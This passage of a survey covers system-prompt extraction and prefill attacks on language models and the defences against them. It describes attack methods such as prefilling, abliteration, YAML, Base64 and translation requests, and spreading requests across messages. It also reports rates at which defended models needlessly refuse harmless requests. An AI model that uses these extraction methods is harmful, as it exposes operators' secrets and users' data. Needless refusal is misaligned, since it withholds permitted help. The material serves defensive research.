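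A separate rule on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 lets only the account that created a reasoning block, or an account linked to it, use that block. If another account sends the block, the API drops it and continues with the request. Anthropic says this helps keep a shared or leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* had already recovered secrets from the reasoning in published sessions.

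### Whether a model notices a prefill

If a provider doesn't block prefills, the model itself might resist them. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied whether models can tell that somebody else wrote part of their output. They were concerned about safety tests, in which evaluators often write the start of a reply, or a whole history of misbehaviour, to see whether a model continues it. A model that recognises that it didn't write the text might behave well only for that reason.

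A model might also reject a harmful prefill because it is harmful, without noticing that the words aren't its own. The researchers therefore used trivial choices, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 such questions. The researchers asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept the ones it always answered the same way.

Researchers inserted text arguing for or against the model's usual choice as roughly the first 25 words of its answer, as reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, or as a complete earlier reply followed by a user's request for a final answer. For closed models that don't accept prefilled reasoning, they put the reasoning in a marked block at the start of the visible answer.

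The researchers then measured *detection* by asking the model whether any of its earlier words had been inserted and requiring it to answer without reasoning first. They measured *resistance* by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position departed from the inserted text.

When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9–35% of cases, depending on where it stood, and never denied having written text that was its own. The researchers also report balanced accuracy, which averages the two kinds of correct answer:

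$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{inserted text detected} + \text{own text recognised}}{2}$$

A model that always claims authorship scores 50%. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on inserted reasoning. It recognised its own text every time, so it must have detected 35.2% of the insertions. Asking in a more favourable way raised this to 95%, so the lower figures underestimate what the model can detect.

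Detecting an insertion and resisting it turned out to be largely separate. Across all the models and conditions, the correlation between them was only 0.08. These are the cases in which Opus 4.5 did one without the other:

| Where the inserted text stood | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Block marked as reasoning | 11% | 25% |
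| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

A model that detects a prefill may still leak a secret. When the prefill was at the start of the answer, the model could tell in more than a quarter of cases that the words weren't its own, but continued from them anyway. If those words had begun to state a secret, it might have finished the sentence. The model was also asked about authorship only after it had continued, when a leak would already have happened.

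The 9% detection rate must be for invented earlier replies, because the rates for the other two positions were at least 28%. So Opus 4.5 was worst at detecting the kind of tampering that callers can still use on newer Claude models. It still returned to its own preference in at least 28% of those cases.

Wang and colleagues found that whether a model detected prefilled text depended mainly on the text's style, and whether it resisted depended mainly on whether the text contradicted its preference. Text that imitates the model's style would probably be harder to detect. The resistance rates may not apply to secrets, because a preference for indie games comes from training, while an order to keep a system message private usually comes from the operator.

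The results from more realistic transcripts are harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly, but the researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5's own bad behaviour for comparison, and a model that disowned all bad behaviour would score just as well. On transcripts of programming tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some GPT-5.2 transcripts, and Opus 4.5 mentioned these as a clue. Removing the tags changed the results substantially.

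### How a model could recognise its own words

A model's next-token probabilities contain information about how likely its own words were. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied whether models use such information. They measured entropy, the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06 nats.

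Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model read all the answers. Each model's entropy was lowest when it read its own answers. The models' answers can sound very similar, so this recognition doesn't require an obvious difference in style. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

Before the open model OLMo-3 32B learned to act as an assistant, its entropy was about the same on its own text as on other text. After training on example conversations, it had lower entropy on its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant turn. Further training extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text without a chat template. These models may therefore treat a prefill differently from their own words even if no developer has trained them to detect one.

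Part of the explanation is surprise, meaning how unlikely the model had predicted the latest input token to be. An internal signal tracked this surprise, and changing the signal changed the entropy of what followed. Chat models also tended to settle on a topic before writing their first word, and a prefill on a different topic made them less certain.

Surprise should help with detecting extraction attempts, because the openings that help an attacker most are ones the model would rarely have chosen. But surprise doesn't prove tampering, because a model sometimes samples an unlikely word by itself. Surprise also doesn't automatically produce a warning. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked models directly whether a reply had been prefilled, the models could detect it, but they used a different mechanism, which became active only just before they answered.

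### J-Anchor

Two defences from November 2026 are meant to make models refuse despite a prefill. Their developers tested both on harmful requests, not on leaks of system messages or user data, so the results are only indirect evidence that the defences keep such information confidential.

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) used the Jacobian lens, a method that relates a network's internal values to words in its vocabulary, to track two signals inside models as they processed a prefill. The refusal signal was the strength of words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harmfulness signal was the strength of words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both faded during the prefill. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to about its level for a harmless request, but the harmfulness signal was still detectable. The models apparently still represented the request as harmful after they had lost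 the tendency to refuse it.

J-Anchor measures both signals at the assistant header, before the model reads any of the prefill. If they are close to normal for harmless requests, it does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal:

$$z^{*} = \rho \max(z_R, z_H)$$

The scores $z_R$ and $z_H$ show how far refusal and harmfulness stand above the average for harmless requests, in standard deviations, and $\rho$ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. At each prefilled token, J-Anchor adds enough to the network's internal values to make up the shortfall:

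$$\max(0,\; z^{*} - z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the current refusal score. Suppose that refusal starts at 1.5, harmfulness at 2, and $\rho$ is 3. The target is then 6, and if the refusal score drops to 1, the correction is 5. (The full method does this separately for several directions in the network.) The target is well above both starting scores, so J-Anchor strengthens the refusal as well as restoring it. It keeps watching while the model writes and steps in again if the refusal signal falls below its starting level.

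The table shows results on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that may look harmful. The short prefill was one fixed opening, and the long one was 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then the rate with it.

| Model | Short prefill succeeds | Long prefill succeeds | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
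| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% |

The models scored about the same as before on two sets of 100 maths problems. The increase in needless refusals is less certain, because it depends on which model judges them. On another set of harmless requests, J-Anchor raised Gemma's refusal rate from 22.7% to 26.7% according to the main judge, and from 3.0% to 11.7% according to a second judge.

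Changes in random directions also reduced the success rate of short prefills on Gemma to 0.3%, so the choice of direction mattered little on that model. On the other three models, random changes left the success rate at 34.5% or more. Yang and colleagues didn't test prefills designed to get around J-Anchor.

J-Anchor might protect secrets in some cases. It can act on a strong refusal signal alone, and a model instructed to keep its system message private may well produce one when a user asks for it. But a request to repeat text isn't harmful in itself, so if the model had no such instruction, or didn't follow it closely, there might be no refusal for J-Anchor to preserve. The method also needs access to the neural network while it runs, so a provider or a company that hosts its own model could use it, but a developer who rents a closed model couldn't.

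### INSEP

Someone who downloads a model can leave J-Anchor out, but INSEP changes the weights, so its protection stays with the model. Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan Chase designed INSEP mainly against abliteration, an attack that edits the weights to remove refusals. The attacker compares the network's average internal values for harmful and harmless requests, treats the difference as the direction that produces refusals, and removes that direction from the weights.

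INSEP makes this direction harder to find. If $p$ is a request's position along the direction, the separation between harmful requests $U$ and harmless requests $S$ is

$$d = \frac{(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

If two groups each have a variance of 1 and their averages are 3 apart, their separation $d$ is 4.5. If training brings the averages to 0.5 apart, the separation falls to 0.125. INSEP trains a small set of extra parameters to reduce $d$ while the model keeps refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

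Another part of the training teaches the model to refuse after a prefill that agrees to a harmful request. The prefill changes at every step. This directly addresses the weakness that Struppek and colleagues call shallow alignment, because the model learns to break off a reply that has already begun.

On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP lowered the average harm score across five attacks from 0.50 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the prefill attack alone, the score fell from 0.101 to 0.022. Because the undefended model already scored low on that attack, this test doesn't show how well INSEP would work against a prefill that usually succeeds. LAT, an older defence not specifically trained against prefills, reached 0.002, but its replies were less coherent and it answered fewer questions directly.

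INSEP only slightly affected Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary performance. The model refused 6.4% of harmless requests, up from 5.1%, and its MMLU score hardly changed. Brugere and colleagues also combined harm, reply quality and MMLU into one score, which averaged 0.80 with INSEP and 0.47 without any defence. Across the study's eight models, the score with INSEP ranged from 0.63 on a Mistral model to 0.85 or more on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

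The owner of the weights can still try other attacks. Brugere and colleagues didn't test attackers who retrain the model on harmful examples or who search for a new refusal direction after INSEP has changed it. Attackers also found the refusal direction using requests that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. The researchers say INSEP makes attacks harder but not impossible.

The training against prefills is more relevant to confidentiality. A developer could train a model on replies that begin to quote a system message and then break off, but Brugere and colleagues used only refusals of harmful requests.

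## Defences for the system message and how they were tested

Rejecting prefills doesn't stop extraction requests sent as ordinary messages. An operator can defend against those by rewording the system message, replacing it with something unreadable, or screening users' messages and the model's replies. The developer can also train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions.

Researchers have tested most of these defences against attacks that predate them. Adaptive attacks, which are changed in response to the defence, are a harder test and a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

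### Telling the model to keep quiet

The simplest defence is an instruction not to disclose the system message. In *Just Ask*, such an instruction lowered the average similarity between the extracted and true text by only 6.0%. Das, Amini and Wu (2025) report much better results on some models in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. They attacked five models with three kinds of request for an exact copy, and counted an attack as successful if the reply had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the system message. Without a defence, 29% to 99% of attacks succeeded. With the instruction, none succeeded on GPT-4 or GPT-4.1, but about 65% to 75% still did on Gemma 2.

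Some of these figures are probably wrong, though. For each model and set of prompts, all three attacks have exactly the same success rate against the order, such as 78.70% on Falcon 3 with role descriptions. Three different requests are unlikely to give identical results every time.

Das and colleagues also tried a "sandwich" defence, which puts safety instructions before and after the system message. With this defence, attack success rates varied by attack but were 6% or less on every model except Gemma 2, where they ranged from 19% to 68%.

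### Searching for better wording

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, use a language model to search for a protective text. They leave the system message $P$ unchanged and add a short text $S$, called a shield, after it, because models often give later instructions more weight. The search tries to reduce leakage $L$ while keeping usefulness $U$ above a minimum:

$$\min_S L(P \oplus S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(P \oplus S) \geq \tau$$

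The symbol $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other, and $\tau$ is set to a value such as 0.9.

GPT-4o-mini first writes five shields. The software tests each one with 50 extraction requests and a set of ordinary questions. It then shows GPT-4o-mini the ten best shields so far, with their scores, and asks for five better ones. The process repeats for up to ten rounds and needs only API access to the model the shield is meant to protect.

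Let $r_a$ be the share of the system message's tokens that attack $a$ recovers in the right order. The most successful attack matters most to an operator, but if the search looked only at that attack, it would ignore progress against all the others. Jawad and Brunel therefore use a smoothed maximum:

$$L = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta r_a}, \qquad \beta = 10$$

If one attack recovers 60% of the tokens and the other 49 recover 20% each, $L$ is 0.66, slightly above the true maximum of 0.60. The search can stop once $L$ falls below 0.65 and usefulness is high enough. It can therefore accept a shield that lets one attack recover 64% of the message, provided the other 49 recover nothing.

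The main test used three OpenAI models, 60 system messages and several collections of attacks that the search had not seen. One collection was Raccoon, the catalogue of handwritten requests that did well in *Just Ask*. A language model judged whether each reply contained a full paraphrase of the system message. These are the average success rates of Raccoon's 59 requests on 30 system messages written for realistic applications:

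| Model | No defence | Plain order | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

A plain instruction not to reveal the system message did little to protect GPT-4.1-mini, but Das and colleagues found that one stopped every attack they tried on the larger GPT-4.1. The models and attacks differed, so little can be inferred from either result about how well the instruction would work in other cases.

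The shield did much better, but the published averages don't show how well it would stop an attacker who tried every request. A 5% success rate could mean that each request works on one system message in 20, or that three of the 59 requests work on every message and the others never work. In the second case, the shield would be useless against that attacker.

Zheng and colleagues' attack-aware order achieved an 18.4% reduction, which they call the practical upper bound for protection through wording when the operator has only API access. PSM also works with only API access, and its results make that bound hard to believe. The two studies use different measures, but testing a single handwritten text couldn't establish an upper bound in any case.

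Jawad and Brunel measured usefulness by comparing each model's answers, with and without the shield, to reference answers from GPT-4o. With the shield, similarity to the reference answers was between 99.7% and 114.8% of its original level. These percentages are averages of the ratios for individual questions, so a score above 100% doesn't necessarily mean that the shield improved the model. For example, if similarity doubles on one question and falls by a quarter on four others, the average is still 100%.

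None of the test attacks was written to defeat a shield. Jawad and Brunel acknowledge that a shield may not work against kinds of attack missing from the search.

### When a request looks like formatting

A model may refuse to state its instructions but supply them as a configuration file. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system messages containing information such as keys and internal policies. They kept the 46 that the models refused to reveal when asked directly, then asked for the instructions in various formats and codes. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the replies and counted any disclosure as a leak, even a partial or paraphrased one.

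Another defence that was tested has gpt-oss-120b rewrite the system message once before deployment, turning a loose request for confidentiality into explicit rules. In the published example, the original message says that a key is strictly confidential. The new version forbids revealing any part of the key or anything that could help reconstruct it. It states that this rule overrides all other requests, but doesn't mention formats or codes.

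The table gives leak rates before and after the rewrite for YAML, a common format for configuration files, and for Base64:

| Model | YAML | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.7% → 63.0% | 8.7% → 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.8% → 34.8% | 4.3% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.9% → 4.3% | 4.3% → 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1% → 54.3% | 8.7% → 4.3% |
| Mistral Small | 65.5% → 24.1% | 20.7% → 0.0% |
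| Phi-3.5-MoE | 76.7% → 50.0% | 16.7% → 0.0% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 50.0% → 29.4% | 26.5% → 0.0% |

Sahu and colleagues think the models treat a request for YAML as a harmless formatting task. YAML also leaves the words as they are, so once the model has written the first field name, it only has to copy the text. Base64 changes every character, so the model has many more chances to make a mistake.

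The rewrite reduced leaks in both formats on every model, but more than half of the YAML requests still worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3. On Llama 3, some other requests succeeded slightly more often. For example, leaks in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, rose from 60.9% to 65.2%.

The rates for the last three models are multiples of 1/29, 1/30 and 1/34, so the researchers apparently tested those models on fewer than 46 messages. They didn't check whether the rewritten rules made the models less useful, or try requests designed to get around the rules. The main weakness is that the rewritten message in the example still contains the key. Leaving the key out would protect it better than any wording.

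### Replacing the text with something unreadable

Pape and colleagues accept that the system message may leak and try to make the leaked text worthless. Their method, prompt obfuscation, looks for a replacement $\mathbf{s}_{\text{obf}}$ that makes the model behave as it would with the original message $\mathbf{s}$:

$$\underset{\mathbf{s}_{\text{obf}}}{\arg\min} \sum_{\mathbf{u} \in \mathcal{U}} \ell(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{s}_{\text{obf}}, \mathbf{u})$$

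Here $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of sample questions, and $\ell$ measures how much the model's output changes when the replacement is used instead of the original. The search starts with random content and adjusts it to reduce this difference. The operator needs no labelled data, because the model's answers under the original system message serve as the targets.

In one version, the replacement consists of ordinary tokens, but these failed to hide the instruction. A replacement for a request to answer in a pirate accent was mostly gibberish but still contained the words "Speak pirate tone". When Pape and colleagues tried to make the text less readable, the model's answers differed more from the originals.

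The other version changes the vectors the model uses to represent tokens. These vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary, so no exact text corresponds to them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried 105 extraction requests against each of seven instructions about style. An average of 11 to 28 requests, depending on the style, recovered at least 90% of the text when the model used the original instructions, compared with none when it used the replacement vectors.

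The model also answered much as before. On one set of questions, its answers with the replacement had a ROUGE-L score of 0.42 against its answers with the original, while its answers with no instruction scored 0.28. Two sets of answers generated with the original instruction scored only 0.41 against each other, because the model samples its words. For the token version, Pape and colleagues report the best value each metric reached at any point in the search. If they did the same for the vectors, that could explain how the replacement scored higher than the original.

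Pape and colleagues also attacked their own defence, giving the attacker the model's weights and the replacement vectors. Looking up the nearest token to each vector produced little except noise. A stronger attack searched for readable text that had the same effect on the model, and it recovered fragments such as "pirate accent". An outsider who can only send messages would not have the weights or vectors that these attacks use.

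Obfuscating a system message can hide how an instruction is worded, but the instruction's effects must remain visible or the product stops working. A user can find out that an assistant talks like a pirate without seeing the vectors that replace its system message. If a bot gives a discount code to customers who qualify, the obfuscated version must also be able to produce that code.

*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar replacement in the model's vector space. According to the abstract of an earlier version (2025), the method protected 94.70% of 264 combinations of model and system message, compared with 42.80% for the next-best defence. SysVec, a related proposal from *You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025), encodes the instructions as vectors inside the model.

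An operator who rents a closed model normally can't use any of these methods. As Zheng and colleagues explain, ProxyPrompt needs the model's weights to find a replacement for the system message, and ordinary APIs accept system messages only as text. The provider would have to add support on its own servers.

### Checking replies before the user sees them

An output filter compares each reply with the system message. A common version blocks any reply that contains five consecutive words from it. Suppose that the message tells a shop's bot to "never offer more than ten percent":

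| What the model writes | Longest shared run of words | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| never offer more than ten percent | 6 | Block |
| Ten percent is the most I can offer | 2 | Allow |
| ne jamais proposer plus de dix pour cent | 0 | Allow |
| bmV2ZXIgb2ZmZXIgbW9yZSB0aGFuIHRlbiBwZXJjZW50 | 0 | Allow |

The last two lines are a French translation and the Base64 version. All four give the attacker the same information, but the filter catches only the first. The filter can also block useful replies. If the system message contains the shop's returns policy, a customer who asks about returns should see that text.

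Jawad and Brunel tested a five-word filter with the Raccoon requests, then added an instruction to answer in another language. These are the success rates on the same 30 realistic system messages:

| Model | Original requests: no defence → filter | In another language: no defence → filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% → 18% | 35% → 32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% → 3% | 59% → 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% → 5% | 17% → 11% |

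With a PSM shield instead of the filter, between 3% and 9% of the requests in another language succeeded.

A filter can look much more effective if the test contains only requests for exact copies of the system message. Das and colleagues tested a filter on 45 combinations of model, prompts and attack, and the attack success rate was 5% or less in 40 of them. Their attacks asked for the system message word for word, and the filter is designed to catch that kind of leak.

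Translation attacks still work on some recent models. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports attempts to extract secrets from system messages and lists nine models that leaked a secret to a translation technique, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7 Flash. The list for a paraphrasing technique is much longer and includes GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.20.

A filter on the chat window also misses text that the model writes elsewhere. If an assistant can fill in forms, an attacker might get it to write its system message in a comment field that the attacker can read later. In the EXTRAHERO tests, agents typed their answers into a web page, so a filter on chat replies would not have checked them. The operator has to check everything the model writes, including the contents of tool calls.

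*PromptKeeper* (2024) uses a statistical test, rather than a search for shared words, to judge whether a reply reveals the system message. The test is based on how likely the model was to produce that reply. This kind of test could in principle catch a French translation of an English system message, which shares no words with the original but is much more likely to be written when the original is in the model's context. But ordinary answers also depend on the system message, so the operator has to decide how strong the evidence must be.

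When the test finds a leak, PromptKeeper has the model answer again with a dummy system message and sends the user that answer. A normal-looking answer gives attackers less information than a refusal, from which they could infer that their last request had nearly worked.

### Looking for a pattern across messages

Other defences check the user's messages before the model reads them. *Proxy Barrier* sends each message to a second model whose only job is to repeat it. If the second model does anything else, the software treats the message as an attempt to override instructions and blocks it. The reported effectiveness is up to 98.8%. However, a polite request for the system message might pass the check, because the second model may simply repeat it.

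Some attackers spread an extraction over many messages that look harmless individually. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, by Nayan and colleagues, presents AdvGuard, a three-stage defence that looks for links between these messages.

A small classifier first gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1, and messages above 0.8 can be blocked at once. AdvGuard then converts the other messages into embeddings and links each one to the most similar earlier message in the session, if the similarity $w_{ij}$ is high enough. For each group $C$ of linked messages, it adds up the similarities:

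$$s_C = \sum_{(i,j) \in C} w_{ij}$$

Someone who sends 30 versions of the same request, each with a similarity of 0.8 to an earlier one, creates 29 links and gets a score of 23.2. A customer who asks five loosely related questions, with similarities of 0.5, gets a score of 2. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores.

A high score can also come from a harmless user who keeps asking for changes to an e-mail, so in the last stage a neural network looks at how the messages in the group are linked. If the network classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

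Nayan and colleagues compared AdvGuard with other defences against PLeak and LeakAgent, two automated attacks that search for effective requests. They used four fairly small models. The table gives the range of results across both attacks and all four models, where 1 means that every attempt succeeded:

| Defence | Complete message and nothing else | Complete message within a longer reply |
|---|---|---|
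| None | 0.73–0.95 | 0.74–0.98 |
| Sandwich | 0.22–0.93 | 0.37–0.95 |
| Output filter | 0.00–0.19 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 0.00–0.04 | 0.01–0.14 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| AdvGuard | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.09 |

The sandwich defence in this test put reminders around the user's message, whereas Das and colleagues put them around the system message. AdvGuard leaked far less than the sandwich or the filter, but PromptKeeper did at least as well on both measures. AdvGuard's advantage is that it needs only the user's messages, so an operator can put it in front of a closed model.

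Partial leaks were more common than the table shows. On Qwen 2.5, LeakAgent almost never recovered the complete message when AdvGuard protected it, but an attacker could still have learned a good deal from the text it did recover. That text had a ROUGE-L score of 0.52 against the original, compared with 0.94 without a defence.

AdvGuard also relies on the classifier alone to stop attacks until a group contains 30 messages. The researchers chose this minimum because detection was unreliable with smaller groups. In one test, AdvGuard detected 98% of attacks with a minimum of 30 messages but only 62% with a minimum of ten. But many attacks need far fewer than 30 messages, and most of the extractions reported in *Just Ask* took only one.

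On its own, the classifier caught at least 95% of the attack messages in one set of tests, but only 69% in another set where the attacks were hidden among normal conversations.

When attacks are rare, most of the messages AdvGuard flags could come from ordinary users. It wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless messages in the main tests. If ten out of 10,000 messages are attacks and AdvGuard catches them all, it could also raise about 340 false alarms. A false alarm in the last stage ends the customer's session.

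The published F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, understate the problem of false alarms. Nayan and colleagues say that one message in ten in these tests was an attack. For one test, they report a 3.40% false-alarm rate and a 99.95% detection rate, which should give an F1 score of about 87%, but they report 98.11%. That is close to the score expected if half the messages were attacks. Their score of 85.74% in a separate test that mixed several attacks does fit the stated proportion.

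AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per message and handled about 22 messages a second, compared with 35 to 39 for two simpler detectors.

The researchers call PLeak and LeakAgent adaptive because both can use earlier results to improve later requests. Such attacks are a harder test than a fixed list of requests, but nobody redesigned them to defeat AdvGuard. An attacker who knew how AdvGuard worked could make consecutive messages as different as possible, or divide them among several accounts. Nayan and colleagues argue that this would make extraction slower and more expensive, but they didn't test either method, and their threat model excludes cooperation between accounts. All their test messages were in English, so they also didn't test whether AdvGuard would link an English request to the same request in Japanese.

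### Training the model to put the operator first

A developer can train a model to follow the operator's instructions when they conflict with the user's. OpenAI's harmony format ranks the operator above the user. This training could make the model more reliably obey an instruction to keep the system message secret, without adding a filter or changing the message.

But a ranking only helps when instructions conflict. If the operator hasn't asked for secrecy, a request to repeat the system message doesn't contradict anything in it, so a model that complies hasn't broken the ranking. If the operator has asked for secrecy, the model still has to recognise indirect requests for the secret information. The models that Sahu and colleagues tested refused direct requests but often gave the same information as YAML, evidently because they didn't recognise the secret in that form.

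*You Can't Steal Nothing* makes a similar objection to defences that train models not to repeat their context when they recognise a known attack. Its researchers used a new attack to extract system messages from applications built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers can add each new attack to the training data, but a request that looks different enough will still work.

### Whether the system message should be secret

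OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises operators in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system message as a secret or a security control. Zhang and colleagues concluded much the same from their extraction experiments, writing that "prompts are not secrets". Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat apps, and xAI has published those for Grok.

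Many developers want to keep their system messages secret, partly for commercial reasons. Jawad and Brunel point out that people sell prompts on online marketplaces and that a competitor could use a copied prompt to reproduce a service. This matters most to a small company whose product is largely a set of instructions for somebody else's model. Anthropic gives away much less when it publishes a prompt, because its main product is the model.

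Keeping the system message secret makes a product's behaviour harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying, because a competitor may not need the text. Pape and colleagues built replacements for system messages that made a model behave as it did with the originals, using the model's outputs as the target. Someone who collected enough replies from a product could try the same thing with another model, although they would have less information to work with.

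The other argument is that a leaked system message helps with later attacks, since it reveals the model's tools and rules. Li and colleagues' hijacking test on a chatbot supports this, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the extracted message.

Both sides can be right, because an operator can assume that the message will leak and still make it hard to extract. But a low leak rate can be dangerous if it persuades an operator that it is safe to put a password in the message. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and attackers make 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or more than 99%. One success may be enough to steal the password, though a leak does no harm if it reveals only a friendly greeting.

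### Where a support bot should keep its information

Suppose the context of a shop's support bot contains an API key for the delivery company, a rule that the bot may offer discounts of up to 15%, and the logged-in customer's record. In *AI Security for Executives Part 7*, Allegrezza names API credentials and transaction limits among the things that shouldn't be in any prompt. But the bot needs some of the customer's record to answer questions.

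| Information | Where to keep it | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| API key | In the server's store for passwords and keys | The result of the delivery query |
| Discount limit | In the software that processes orders | An approved offer or a refusal |
| Customer record | In the customer database, behind the login | The fields needed for the current question |

The model never needs to see the API key. When a customer asks about a parcel, the model requests a delivery check for the order, and the shop's server adds the key and contacts the delivery company. Because the key isn't in the model's input, no request can make the model copy it. An attacker might still get the model to misuse the delivery tool, so the key should only permit what the bot has to do, such as reading a parcel's status.

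If the discount limit is only an instruction to the model, a persuasive customer might get 40% off, so the order software should check every discount before applying it. That enforces the limit but doesn't keep it secret, because a customer can ask for different discounts and see which ones the software accepts. If the limit is a whole number from 0 to 30, a customer who halves the range each time can find it in at most five questions. To hide the limit, a shop can have the server make one offer per order and refuse to negotiate. The rule can stay in the system message if the shop doesn't mind customers knowing it.

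The server should identify the customer from the login and load only that person's data. The model shouldn't be able to set the customer number, since a user could prompt it to use someone else's. Other customers' records would then never enter the context, unlike the patients' records in Otroshi Shahreza's hospital portal. Answering a question about a late parcel doesn't require the customer's payment details, so the server can leave those out too.

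The logged-in customer's own data can still leak if the bot reads outside text, such as a product review with planted instructions. The shop should therefore restrict where the bot can send messages and which forms it can fill in. The server should enforce these restrictions too, because the planted text may cause the model to ignore them.

The system message would then contain the bot's name and tone, the returns policy, and instructions for using the tools. A competitor might want a copy, and the shop could reasonably use a shield or a filter to make that harder. But if the whole message appeared online, the shop wouldn't have to replace a key or notify a customer.
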